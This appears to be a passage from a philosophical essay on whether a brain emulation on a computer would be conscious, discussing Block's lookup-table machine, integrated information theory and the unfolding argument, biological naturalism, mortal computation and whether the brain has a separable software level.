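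That second point also applies to the emulation, because technicians designed it to copy a person. It removes one reason to believe that the copy feels pain, but it is not evidence that the copy feels none. If the technicians produced accurate screams by reproducing whatever causes pain in people, then the copy feels pain even though its design explains the screams.

One obvious way to avoid liberalism is to use a more detailed theory. Block distinguishes functionalists who take their theory of the mind from common sense from those who take it from scientific psychology. Common sense is too coarse. Drinkers recognise the taste of tannin in wine at once, but there are no common-sense beliefs about what causes that taste or what it leads to. Two unfamiliar sensations could therefore fit the same common-sense description and still feel different. A scientific theory could distinguish them, and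 it could also exclude little men who work from a card, if they process information differently from a person.

A description that includes more of the inner workings could also exclude other creatures with mental states. Suppose visitors from another planet converse, grieve and complain of toothache, but store their memories on a principle that no human brain uses. If pain is whatever fills a certain role in the full human psychology, the visitors have never been in pain. Defining the inputs and outputs raises the same difficulty. If the theory defines them as impulses in neurons, a creature without neurons has none, but if it defines them as any signals that stand in the right pattern, many unlikely systems will qualify.

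The dilemma is most damaging to functionalism as a definition, which has to cover everything that is in pain and nothing else. The supervenience claim requires less and allows the visitors to be in pain under a description of their own, so a finer F cannot make it chauvinistic. A finer F makes the claim safer but less informative, because fewer pairs of systems match. If F included all of the physics, only physical duplicates would match. The danger for the emulation is therefore liberalism.

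Block also gives a reason to think that the description doesn't have to include everything. He imagines a distant region where tiny people fly spaceships in ways that imitate our electrons and protons. A traveller who ate and breathed there for a few years would come to consist mostly of this imitation matter. Block sees no reason why the traveller should feel less pain, because the electrochemical mechanisms of the synapses would work just as before. If he is right, some physical detail is irrelevant to the mind, but the case doesn't settle whether the chemistry of the synapses is also irrelevant.

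The right level may also depend on the mental state. Block thinks that a crowd of little men who carried out the operations of human psychology, such as storing and comparing sentences, would have some claim to remember and believe things. He finds it much more doubtful that the crowd would see red.

### The lookup-table machine

In 1981 Block described a machine meant to show that no description of a system's inputs and outputs is enough to establish even that it is intelligent. In Pelczar's updated version, surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the body by radio to a computer that runs a workbook of numbered spreadsheets. Each row of a sheet contains a possible state of the sense organs, the motor signals to send back, and the number of the sheet to open next. The computer finds the row that matches the incoming signals, sends the motor signals and opens the next sheet. If there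 were only one sheet, the body would always respond in the same way to the same input and could never learn. The workbook therefore has a separate sheet for every possible history, so the body's response can depend on everything that has happened to it. Someone has filled in the cells so that, whatever happens, the body does exactly what it would have done with its own brain.

Block's original machine only holds typed conversations, but even for a short one the table is enormous. It needs a reply for every series of remarks that the other speaker could have typed so far. Suppose that this speaker makes five remarks of 100 characters each, and that on average only two choices of each character would make sense. Then:

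possible remarks: N = 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

possible histories of one to five remarks: N + N² + N³ + N⁴ + N⁵ ≈ N⁵ = 2⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰

The machine's own replies don't increase the total, because the table has one reply for each history. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing the table for a conversation of a few minutes would require each atom to hold more than 10⁷⁰ replies.

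Block concluded that the machine is about as intelligent as a toaster. Whoever filled in the table may have thought hard about the responses, but the machine only looks them up. Most functionalists agree, and they conclude that intelligence depends on a system's inner workings as well as its responses.

Pelczar disagrees. He argues that our beliefs and desires are the features mainly responsible for the behaviour we normally treat as evidence of them, and that these features are our brains' input-output properties. The second premise is questionable. An input-output property is a pattern in which certain signals go out after certain others come in, and the brain's wiring produces that pattern. Explaining the behaviour by the pattern is rather like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it can induce sleep. Pelczar also argues that natural selection favoured brains for how they make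 bodies respond, but he admits that thinking might have as much to do with how the brain produces those responses as with the fact that it produces them. His case therefore depends on showing that nobody has a good reason to require more than the right responses for thinking.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson give one such reason. In a person, what happens on Monday changes the state that produces Tuesday's responses, whereas the machine's responses were all there from the start, and only its place in the table changes. Pelczar answers by imagining a demon who has written down every way in which Pelczar's brain could respond at any moment, and who consults the notebook to put the brain into the right state at each moment. Pelczar thinks that he would still have all his beliefs. He may be right, but his story still includes a brain whose parts go through the same states in the same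 order as before. Mainstream functionalists object to the spreadsheets precisely because they contain nothing that corresponds to those parts.

He does better against the objection that intelligence consists in avoiding hopelessly long searches, as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed. A brain that needed far more energy than ours to do the same thinking would be inefficient, but it is hard to see why it would not think at all. There is also no obvious point at which a system becomes efficient enough to have a mind.

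The table is too large for anyone ever to build the machine, so the example bears mainly on the strong sense of "fix", which also covers merely possible systems. Someone interested only in actual machines could say that anything that responds like a person for long will need something like a person's inner organisation. The machine is not a counterexample to this claim, but the claim is a guess about engineering that nobody has shown to be true.

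### Fine enough to determine behaviour

In 1995, David Chalmers argued that a system's organisation fixes its experience under the laws of nature. His general rule was that the organisation must be described in enough detail to determine the system's behavioural dispositions. For the brain, he thought the level of neurons would probably be enough, and that a coarser level might also be enough.

The rule has some appeal because it ties the choice of level to something people can observe. If a description leaves out whatever determines whether the person says "red" or "green" when asked about the apple, it is clearly missing something. But a bare list of inputs and outputs also determines behavioural dispositions, since it lists them. Chalmers avoids this result because he uses "organisation" to mean a pattern of causal relations among a system's parts. Two systems therefore have to match part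 by part, and the spreadsheets do not match the neurons. The requirement of matching parts is then what rules out the bare list, and the clause about behaviour sets only a minimum level of detail.

It also isn't clear how many parts the description needs. The little men's card shows one undivided state of the whole person, and their table determines everything the person would do. To exclude the little men, Chalmers has to require a description that divides the person into more parts, but the clause about behaviour doesn't justify that requirement.

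The clause also doesn't settle which dispositions count. People slur their words after a bottle of wine, and a description of neural signals alone will not predict this. Either the description must include some chemistry, or there must be a reason to treat alcohol as outside interference rather than as an input. Block faced the same question when a critic asked about floods that would disrupt the billion people with radios, and he answered that whoever specifies a system gets to say what its inputs are. An engineer can reasonably do this, but if the description is supposed to fix whether anyone is in pain, what counts as an input can't depend on somebody's choice. The clause works best as a cautionary rule that a description is too coarse if it fails to determine behaviour, and that a finer one is safer.

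### Integrated information theory

Some scientists believe that even an exact match at the level of neurons is not enough to fix a mind's state. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), experience depends on a system's physical causal structure, meaning how its parts affect one another.

Integrated information theory starts from what its defenders regard as undeniable features of every experience, such as being specific and being a single whole, and requires corresponding features of the physical system. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation for a system of units that are each either on or off. An investigator puts the system into every possible state and records the probability of each next state. From these probabilities, the investigator calculates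 a set of units' system integrated information, φₛ, which measures how much difference the set makes to itself as a whole, beyond what its separate pieces do. This involves dividing the set at its weakest point. If the division destroys none of the set's power to affect itself, then φₛ = 0 and the set is not a whole.

Among overlapping sets of units, IIT counts only the one with the highest φₛ as a complex. The cause-effect structure of a complex consists of the causes and effects that groups of units have within it, and the overlaps between those causes and effects. A second number, Φ, is the sum of the integrated information of all these causes, effects and overlaps. According to IIT, Φ is the quantity of experience, and the shape of the structure determines what the experience is like.

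Living tissue has no special status in IIT. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense. IIT is a substrate view only because, in the theory, consciousness depends on how a system physically works, below the level of functional description.

Two systems with the same inputs and outputs can therefore differ in experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives an example of three systems, each with three units, that respond identically and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. The first two are complexes with the same φₛ, but the second has fewer causes, effects and overlaps in its structure, and so a lower Φ. In the third, one unit affects the other two but they don't affect it, so the system's φₛ is 0. According to the theory, a system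 with only feed-forward connections can never be conscious as a whole. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, trace the requirement of feedback to the premise that experience is a unified whole.

### The unfolding argument

In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues challenge this requirement. They argue that any network with feedback can be replaced by one without feedback that gives the same outputs.

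Take a lamp with a push-button that turns it on and off. Two units, A and B, can control it. At each step x is 1 if someone presses the button and 0 otherwise. A goes on if exactly one of x and B is on, B then copies A, and the lamp is on whenever A is. Writing ⊕ for "exactly one of the two is on":

A(t) = x(t) ⊕ B(t − 1), and then B(t) = A(t)

This network is recurrent, meaning that A affects B and, at the next step, B affects A. Unfolding it for three steps takes three copies of each unit, each used only once. A₁ passes its state to B₁, B₁ helps set A₂, and so on along a chain of six units. Suppose both units are off at the start, and someone presses the button at the first and third steps.

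| Step | x | The loop | The chain | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B is 0, so A becomes 1 | A₁ becomes 1 | On |
| 2 | 0 | B is 1, so A stays 1 | B₁ is 1, so A₂ becomes 1 | On |
| 3 | 1 | B is 1, so A becomes 0 | B₂ is 1, so A₃ becomes 0 | Off |

The two networks produce the same output for all eight ways of pressing or not pressing the button in three steps, because they perform the same operations and differ only in which unit performs each one. But no unit in the chain affects an earlier one, so according to IIT, the chain as a whole has φₛ = 0.

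Unfolding a network takes far fewer parts than building a lookup table. A network of n units that runs for T steps unfolds into n × T units. If a brain has 86 billion neurons and each needs an update every millisecond, unfolding an hour of its activity would take about 86 × 10⁹ × 3.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ units. That is more than anyone could build now, but it would easily fit in the universe. The chain can't respond to a fourth step unless someone has added more units, so its dispositions match the loop's only for a limited time. But real experiments also last a limited time, and an experiment of any given length couldn't distinguish the loop from a long enough chain.

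Suppose that scientists test IIT by comparing its predictions with what networks report seeing. A recurrent network and its unfolded version both report seeing a red apple. If the scientists believe both reports, IIT is false, because it implies that the unfolded network sees nothing. If they believe only the recurrent network's report, they must be relying on the theory they are testing, since the two reports are identical. Doerig and colleagues conclude that every theory that identifies experience with causal structure, including IIT, is either false or outside science.

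Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues, who defend such theories, replied that the argument assumes something close to behaviourism, because it allows only outputs to count as evidence of experience. *What we are is more than what we do* similarly argues that consciousness is a matter of "being" rather than "doing", so functional criteria alone cannot settle which systems have it. On this approach, scientists should first test IIT on healthy adult humans, who certainly have experiences, and then apply it to doubtful cases. Marshall and colleagues cite some successes. People don't need the cerebellum for conscious experience, although it has more neurons than the cortex. IIT would predict this, because the cerebellum's circuits mostly run forwards in separate modules. They also cite dreamless deep sleep, in which slow waves break up causal interactions within the cortex.

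These replies show that it can be reasonable to doubt what a system reports, but they don't provide evidence about systems that function identically. The cerebellum does different work from the cortex, and a sleeping brain responds differently from a waking one, so function and causal structure vary together in all these cases. A functionalist can explain the same findings by the difference in function.

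Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem is much more general. They use three mappings to describe a test of any theory of consciousness. Observation yields data about a physical system. The theory predicts an experience from some of the data, such as brain scans. The experimenter infers an experience from other parts of the data, usually reports or other behaviour. If the prediction and the inference disagree, the theory fails the test.

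Suppose a system's insides can vary independently of its reports. Then for any experiment in which a theory's prediction was correct, someone could substitute another system that gives the same reports but has different insides, so that the theory makes a different prediction. The inference about experience is drawn from the reports, so it stays the same and now disagrees with the prediction. Kleiner and Hoel mention replacing a brain with a Turing machine or a cellular automaton, since either can in principle reproduce its responses. They conclude that, given this independence, a system that falsifies the theory always exists, provided the theory makes at least minimally informative predictions. If instead a theory ties experience so closely to reports that the prediction and the inference can never disagree, no experiment could count against it. Kleiner and Hoel treat this as a problem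 with how scientists test theories of consciousness, and they do not single out IIT.

The unfolding argument is therefore much less useful to functionalists than it first appears. Mainstream functionalists hold that the person has experiences and that Block's lookup-table machine, which gives the same reports, has none. They too are relying on a difference in inner workings that cannot be detected from reports. The argument supports only descriptions at the level of input and output, which most functionalists rejected because of Block's machine.

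Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, show what a description at that level leaves out. They had earlier proposed to treat two internal states x and y as the same state whenever the system would give the same output after every possible series w of further inputs:

x ~ y if and only if b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w

Here b_x(w) is the output the system would give if it started in x and then received w. A lookup table for the lamp might have one sheet for an even number of presses in a row, another for the same number with pauses, and so on for every history. All the sheets on which the lamp is on have the same future and merge into one state, as do all those on which it is off. This leaves the description of the loop. Kanai and Ma now think this merging loses something likely to matter for consciousness, and that the description should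 also include what would happen if someone interfered with the system's internal parts.

The lamp example shows how that would help. In the loop, flipping B between any two steps changes what the lamp does next. In the chain, flipping B₁ between the first and second steps has the same effect, but flipping it later has none. The descriptions of the two networks therefore differ once they include the effects of interfering with particular parts. Kanai and Ma claim only that if experience depends on this sort of structure, a simulation that really has the structure has the experience too. Anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must then say which relevant structure it lacks.

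### A computer that simulates four units

IIT gives a definite answer to that challenge. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small system with a simple computer that simulates it. The small system has four on/off units, each of which directly or indirectly affects the others' next states. Four of the computer's 117 units hold the current state of the simulation, and others store the small system's rules as a program. A selecting circuit combines the two to find the next state, and a clock determines when the stored state changes. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step. Apart from that delay, its four state-holding units go through the same sequence of states as the small system indefinitely.

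| | Four-unit system | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step | 1 | 8 |
| Complexes | 1, consisting of all four units | 24 small ones |
| φₛ of the whole | Greater than 0 | 0 |
| Φ | High for its size | 6 or less in each small complex |

When the researchers replaced the four-unit system with a different one and reprogrammed the computer to match, the new system's cause-effect structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's remained much the same. On IIT, then, whatever slight experience the computer's parts might have doesn't depend on what it is simulating. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) goes further and concludes that the computer does not genuinely exist as a single thing, and so can't cause anything as a whole. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the theory.

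The computer matches some of the small system's inner workings as well as its outputs. It has a separate record for each of the four units and computes each new state from those records, so changing P′ affects the later states just as changing P would. The emulation matches the person's neurons in the same way. But it has no direct physical route from one record to the next, because every influence passes through the same selecting circuit and stored program.

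Marshall and colleagues report that the computer still fails if we treat a register and the circuits that serve it as one large unit, and eight updates as one step. IIT allows large units, but they must themselves be unified in the way the theory requires. They say the computer fails at these coarser levels partly because its natural units don't match the simulated ones and partly because so much passes through a few shared components.

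All these values are calculations within the theory, and nobody has observed that the computer has no experience. They show what IIT implies and that it is incompatible with computational functionalism, but they add no evidence that IIT is true. They also concern a system of four units. Extending the result to a human brain relies on the argument that a larger computer of the same design would have the same shared components.

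In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Christof Koch had already applied the view to a case like the emulation, a computer that simulates a brain down to its neurons and synapses. They compare it with a computer simulation of a giant star, which does not bend the space around the machine. The comparison works only if experience is like gravity in this respect, which a computational functionalist denies. Tononi and Koch do accept that the computer is as real as the brain, and that its own physical structure is what matters for consciousness.

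For that reason, Marshall and colleagues' verdict depends on the hardware. They limit their conclusion to conventional computers with a central store and shared circuits, and leave open whether neuromorphic chips, which have many small processors connected rather like neurons, could support a large complex. So the same emulation could see nothing on one machine and see red on another, while giving the same answers about the apple on both.

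## Whether the description must reach down to living chemistry

Integrated information theory ties experience to physical causal structure, but it allows that a silicon brain with the right connections could see red. Biological naturalists are stricter. John Searle, who introduced the term, held that neurobiological processes cause conscious states, but he did not conclude that only brains can have them. People have built artificial hearts, and he thought they might also build a conscious machine once they knew which of the brain's causal powers it needed. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the term for a different claim, now common, that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Seth does not require carbon, so his view allows for other kinds of conscious life, but it rules out consciousness in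 the emulation unless the computer that runs it is in some relevant sense alive.

Searle thought that the contents of thoughts also depend on the brain's causal powers, a claim that is harder to defend. Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that a thought's causal connection to a tree might help make it a thought about that tree, but that it is hard to see how being made of hydrocarbons could help, unless only things made of hydrocarbons can be connected to trees in the right way. The recent debate is mostly about experience.

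### Functions that only living matter performs, and something besides function

People often conflate two claims that can support biological naturalism. Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that living matter performs functions that other materials probably can't. Ned Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) raises the possibility that biology contributes to experience in some way besides carrying out the right functions.

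Seth reports that Cao starts from how evolution builds brains, adding new mechanisms to whatever is already there, so that the parts come to depend on one another in ways no engineer would have chosen. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals between neurons. It passes freely through cell membranes instead of crossing between cells at a synapse, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Seth adds a 2023 finding by Chintaluri and Vogels that some spikes, the electrical pulses by which neurons signal, also protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals.

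A functionalist can accept all this. If Cao is right, no computer fits the person's formal description F once F includes everything that affects what the neurons do. F may still fix experience, but that claim would not apply to any computer. Block's possibility, if it is real, would make the claim false, because a computer could then fit F without having the person's experience.

In a 2026 interview on the podcast Mindscape, Block distinguished a role from its realiser. The role is the abstract organisation, meaning what causes what, and the realiser is the thing that does the causing. Gears, relays and transistors can all realise the role of adding. Block thinks that experience may require a particular kind of realiser, which makes his a substrate view in the broad sense, but he emphasises mechanisms rather than materials. Neurons might work with different ions, or perhaps even with silicon,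 and still support experience if the mechanism were similar enough.

It is hard to say where the role ends and the realiser begins. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post on Block's paper, raises the question of whether the processes Block calls "subcomputational" are themselves computational. A sodium channel in a neuron's membrane opens at certain voltages and lets ions through, so it has a causal role of its own. If experience depends on such channels, a functionalist can include them by giving a more detailed functional description. Block's disagreement with functionalists in general may then be only about how detailed that description must be. His disagreement with computational functionalists would remain if the role requires a real flow of ions across a membrane, because a computer emulation has only numbers that represent that flow.

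### What living tissue has that a computer lacks

To use either claim against the emulation, a biological naturalist has to name the property that matters. In *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (The Splintered Mind, 2026), Eric Schwitzgebel proposed that for any candidate X, the naturalist has to show both that standard, non-living machines can't have X and that nothing can be conscious without it. If X is defined broadly, it's easier to believe that consciousness requires it, but machines can have it too. Defining X narrowly enough to exclude machines means the naturalist needs a better argument that consciousness requires it.

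Peter Godfrey-Smith's candidate, metabolism, illustrates the problem. In the broad sense of taking in and using energy, a computer on a solar panel has a metabolism. Godfrey-Smith therefore emphasises the molecular scale, where spontaneous motion is constant. Living cells work amid this motion, whereas chip designers try to stop it from affecting the result. This excludes ordinary computers, but as Schwitzgebel points out, Godfrey-Smith offers little argument that consciousness requires this kind of metabolism. Godfrey-Smith replied to Schwitzgebel's post that his 2016 paper had the more modest aim of identifying what might help us understand consciousness in people and other animals.

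In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026), Godfrey-Smith has since argued that a nervous system is more than a network of cells that excite and inhibit one another. Brains also produce diffuse electrical rhythms, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. When a fruit fly attends to something, the mechanism seems to involve large-scale oscillations in its brain, and something similar happens in people. He suspects these rhythms are not a by-product.

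If the rhythms affect when neurons fire, an error-free emulation must include their effects, and its records will rise and fall in the same rhythm. It will still lack the electric field that accompanies the rhythm in a brain. The evidence about attention can't show whether the missing field matters, because rhythms and firing change together in the fly. Nonliving things could also produce an oscillating field, so an artificial device might have one even if the emulation's computer does not.

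The biochemist Nick Lane's proposal is more specific. According to Seth, Lane traces feeling to the electrical potentials that metabolism maintains across membranes, first in bacteria and later in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. He also proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria. Even if they do, the question remains open, because anaesthetics also change how neurons signal, and a functionalist would expect that change to end experience.

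### Self-production

Seth's own candidate is autopoiesis, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system continually regenerates its own material parts and, through the same processes, maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. A living cell is the standard example. Car factories and computers are not autopoietic, because they produce cars and computational output rather than their own parts.

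Seth's argument that autopoiesis matters for experience begins with perception. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals, compares the signals it expects with those it gets, and adjusts the guess to reduce the error. Seth holds that these guesses give experience its content. Some of them are about the body's internal state, such as its blood pressure, and serve more to regulate that state than to find out about it. He thinks emotions depend on these guesses about the body, which would explain why emotions feel good or bad while an apple simply looks red and round.

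He then connects this regulation to the survival of single cells through the free energy principle, which Karl Friston developed. To stay alive, an organism must remain within a small range of states, since there are many more ways of being dead. It can't measure directly how far it is straying from that range, but it can reduce a quantity called variational free energy, which sets an upper limit on how surprising its sensory signals are:

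free energy ≥ −ln p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of the signals s according to the organism's model of their causes. Under certain mathematical assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction error. Seth also cites results in physics that link free energy, a statistical quantity, to the energy that cells use. He suggests that metabolism, self-production and perception may all be the same process of minimising free energy.

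This last step is the most speculative, and Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute both the equivalence and the larger claims of the free energy principle. Even if he is right about people, it does not follow that self-production is necessary for experience. Perception could have evolved out of the regulation of cells and still be possible without that regulation. Seth also denies that all living things are conscious, so something besides self-production must distinguish a person from a bacterium. He suggests it might be the integration of many kinds of signal for the sake of survival. But then we need a reason to think that such integration would not be enough without self-production.

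Neurons replace most of their proteins over days, whereas the person sees the apple within a fraction of a second. If a neuron's self-repair stopped for that fraction of a second while everything else continued as usual, it is hard to believe that the apple would disappear from view. Seth could answer that the neuron is still part of a self-producing system during the pause. That seems reasonable, but it makes experience depend on what the system does at other times, a claim that needs its own argument.

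It is also uncertain whether autopoiesis excludes machines. Schwitzgebel describes a solar-powered robot that looks for sunlight, checks its redundant parts for defects, and orders snap-together components to rebuild them. Seth replied that the robot relies on others for ready-made parts, and that a robot able to make its own from generic materials would be much closer to a living system than any existing machine. But people also rely on their surroundings for vitamins and some amino acids, so Schwitzgebel concludes that self-production comes in degrees. The computer that runs the emulation has almost none. But if technicians put the same program into a robot like Schwitzgebel's, a defender of autopoiesis would have to say how much self-production is needed before red looks like anything to the program.

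Cao, Gottlieb and Moore, in a reply to Seth's article, suggest that consciousness requires evaluative states that a system has internalised and integrated. On this view, things must go well or badly for the system from its own standpoint. Schwitzgebel thinks that a sophisticated robot might meet this condition by correcting departures from its goals and weighing many factors at once. He also doubts that consciousness requires valuing things as well as registering them. The person looking at the apple may not care about it, though Cao and colleagues could reply that she cares about other things.

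### Electrochemical signalling

Block's candidate is the way neurons combine electricity and chemistry. A chemical crosses the gap between two cells and starts an electrical pulse in the second, which releases more of the chemical when it reaches the cell's far end. Early theories of the synapse were purely electrical, and it isn't obvious why evolution produced the more complicated arrangement. On Mindscape, Block suggested that this arrangement may have led to consciousness, but he called the idea speculation.

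Block mentioned some evidence from comb jellies (ctenophores), which may have been among the first animals. At one stage of life, their nervous systems appear to be almost entirely electrical. He suggested that this line was an evolutionary dead end, whereas electrochemical nervous systems led to complex animals like us. A commenter under the transcript objected that comb jellies are an evolutionary success because they have survived for so long, and that even at the mostly electrical stage they have chemical synapses where the nervous system meets the senses and muscles.

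The biology may not matter much for Block's purpose. If electrochemical signalling made complex animals possible, it presumably did so by processing signals better. That functional advantage would support Cao's kind of claim, but not the claim that the chemistry contributes something besides function. To support that second claim, we would need a reason to think that two nervous systems could process signals in the same way but differ in experience because only one used chemicals. Block doesn't claim to have such a reason. He says that we have to judge whether another being is conscious by extrapolating from ourselves, either from our computations or from the processes beneath them, and he gives each a probability of 50 per cent.

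### Computation that can't leave its hardware

All the candidates so far are physical properties that a program can represent but not have. Experience might instead be a computation that can't be separated from the thing that performs it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this mortal computation. It exploits the peculiarities of one device, so it is lost when that device is destroyed. An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that it will give the same results on any suitable machine, even after the original machine is scrapped.

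In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2023), Johannes Kleiner argues that computational functionalism itself implies that consciousness is a mortal computation and not a Turing computation, the kind that a digital computer performs. This seems to rule out consciousness in the emulation, unless an immortal computation can realise a mortal one. In the 2024 version, Kleiner leaves that possibility open and adds that the answer depends on details that nobody has worked out.

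Seth points out that if consciousness is a computation, then on some readings of that claim a good enough simulation of the computation should also be conscious, even on an ordinary computer. Seth sees two ways to avoid this conclusion. The simulation may perform a different computation from the one it simulates, even if the results are the same, or computational functionalism may be false. Either way, the simulation's program would not make it conscious.

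He also argues that the brain's computations are mortal. Immortal computation takes a lot of energy, because a computer must constantly correct errors to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, and brains use too little energy to do this. The argument shows that brains probably don't work like digital computers, but it leaves open whether something else could do what they do. A network trained to suit the quirks of one chip may fail when someone copies its settings to another. But on the first chip it still responds to inputs in a definite way, and the second chip could learn to respond in the same way with different settings.

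### Whether the brain has a separable software level

In a computer, someone who knows the program can predict what will happen next without knowing anything about the transistors. The emulation relies on there being a similar level in the brain. EuanMcLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there probably isn't one. He distinguishes two claims that people make about simulated brains:

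- Practical claim: a simulation that leaves out most of the physical detail, and that a computer on Earth could run as fast as a real brain, would have the same conscious experience as that brain.
- Theoretical claim: a simulation with as much detail as we like, down to the atoms if necessary, would be conscious.

He argues only against the practical claim in this post. For it to be true, there has to be a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, specifies everything about the experience, and is causally closed, which means that nothing outside the description affects what happens within it. If s₁ is the complete physical state of the brain at one time, s₂ its state a little later, and a(s) the part of a state that the description keeps, a program P simulates the brain at that level only if:

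P(a(s₁)) = a(s₂), for every s₁ and s₂

No program can do this if something the description leaves out can make two brains with the same a(s₁) later differ in a(s₂).

An atom-level description of the brain would not be simple enough. EuanMcLean estimates that an exact simulation of a brain's 10²⁶ or so atoms would take at least 2 to the power of 10²⁶ operations a second, whereas the most that any ordinary computer on Earth could ever manage is about 2¹⁰⁰. The estimate is so high because the number of operations in an exact quantum simulation doubles with each added particle. With some approximate methods, the number grows only with the cube of the number of particles, but even these would take about 10⁷⁸ operations per step. A description of only the neurons' spikes and connections is far smaller, at roughly 10¹⁵ numbers.

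But spikes and connections don't seem to form a closed system. EuanMcLean quotes Cao on ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries waves of signals between astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells, and these waves affect neural activity. Outside the cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and makes people sleepy. Inside neurons, ATP is a source of another molecule, which takes less than a second to change how they respond to the next stimulus and also helps control how much neurotransmitter they release. A program that tracks only spikes will therefore sometimes make the wrong prediction. Tracking ATP too would mean tracking whatever affects it, such as temperature and electric fields, so the program would no longer be simple.

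EuanMcLean gives evolutionary reasons to expect that the brain's software and hardware are not cleanly separated. Engineers separate the two so that one program can run on many machines, but a brain never has to run another brain's program. The separation also wastes energy, and specialised chips that do without it can be thousands of times more efficient. Natural selection also works like a hurried programmer, who makes whatever small change gets a new feature working without keeping the parts of the code separate.

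A silicon example in Seth's article supports the point about selection. Adrian Thompson used an artificial version of natural selection to configure a reprogrammable chip. Some of the resulting circuits relied on how far their components were from the power supply, and others worked only at a particular room temperature. Nothing in the circuits was alive, and they depended on these physical details because of how Thompson arrived at the design. So if brains lack a software level, the reason may be their evolutionary history rather than their chemistry.

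### What the missing detail would do to the emulation

Commenters under EuanMcLean's post mostly accepted that the details he lists affect neurons, but doubted that this matters. Charlie Steiner said that no interesting system is perfectly closed, including his own laptop, which had a wiring fault that no abstract model of a laptop would mention. EuanMcLean agreed that closure comes in degrees and said that brains have less of it than people expect. Rafael Harth thought EuanMcLean needed to find a mechanism with a major computational role, since the brain might have enough redundancy to compute much the same functions without ATP's influence. EuanMcLean answered that with so many candidates, one probably matters. He may be right, but we would also expect to find a long list of small influences if they all averaged out.

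Seth Herd, who has spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, objected that if experience depended on all these interactions, people would lose consciousness whenever they came near a magnet or their salt balance was off. Since they don't, the brain must tolerate a good deal of disturbance. This is a strong argument against the idea that any experience at all requires every detail. It is weaker against the idea that some details affect what the experience is like, because small changes might well go unnoticed.

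Nate Showell offered evidence for EuanMcLean's side: people can see single photons under some conditions, so events at the scale of molecules sometimes affect experience. However, a photon must set off a signal in a retinal cell before the person sees anything. A description that includes the signals from the eyes would therefore include the photon's effect without tracking any molecules.

Steven Byrnes raised the most important objection. Suppose a building manager flips a coin to decide whether to set the thermostat to 20°C or 20.1°C. The tiny difference changes when a few synapses in a tenant's brain release their chemicals, and after a while he is thinking about something different from what he would have been thinking at the other temperature. Nobody would say that he has a different kind of mind at 20.1°C. The things his brain does reliably, such as producing grammatical sentences,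 are the same in both cases. According to Byrnes, computational functionalists are interested in the algorithm behind this reliable behaviour, and do not claim that a simulation would have exactly the same thoughts in the same order for ever.

Putnam's original proposal already allowed for this. His tables give only the probability of each next state, so they need only a weaker kind of closure, in which the missing detail does not change those probabilities. Noise from the thermostat would not violate this condition, but a steady influence, such as adenosine's effect on a tired person, would have to go into the table. Scientists can investigate whether some manageable description of the brain meets the condition. Seth mentions recent methods for measuring how far a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without its small-scale detail.

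JBlack complained that EuanMcLean's post conflated the claim that a simulation would have the same experience as a particular brain with the claim that it could have any experience. EuanMcLean replied that he was arguing against the first claim and had left the second for later, and said he would edit the post. On this narrower reading, his evidence counts against an emulation that tracks only neurons and connections and is supposed to match the person indefinitely. Such an emulation might still match her for the second or two it takes to see an apple. If it later drifted away from her, its experiences might no longer be hers, but the drift would not show that it had none.

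### Evidence about multiple realisation

Putnam's case for functionalism depended on the claim that creatures with very different brains share mental states. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale challenged this in 1999 by looking at how neuroscientists work. Researchers commonly identify a region in the human brain with a region in a monkey's brain, and use what they learn about one to explain the other. They could not do this if every small difference between species made their brain states different in kind. Bechtel and Mundale argued that multiple realisation seems obvious only because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. If "hungry" covers both a person and an octopus, their brains should be described just as broadly, and under that description the brains may have something in common too.

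Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in their 2016 book on multiple realisation, also require more than a physical difference. They write, in a phrase Seth quotes, that multiple realisation occurs when "relevantly the same function is performed in relevantly different ways". Two corkscrews of different colours don't qualify, because colour doesn't affect how they pull corks. A corkscrew with a lever and one with a rack and pinion are a better case, since they pull the cork by different mechanisms.

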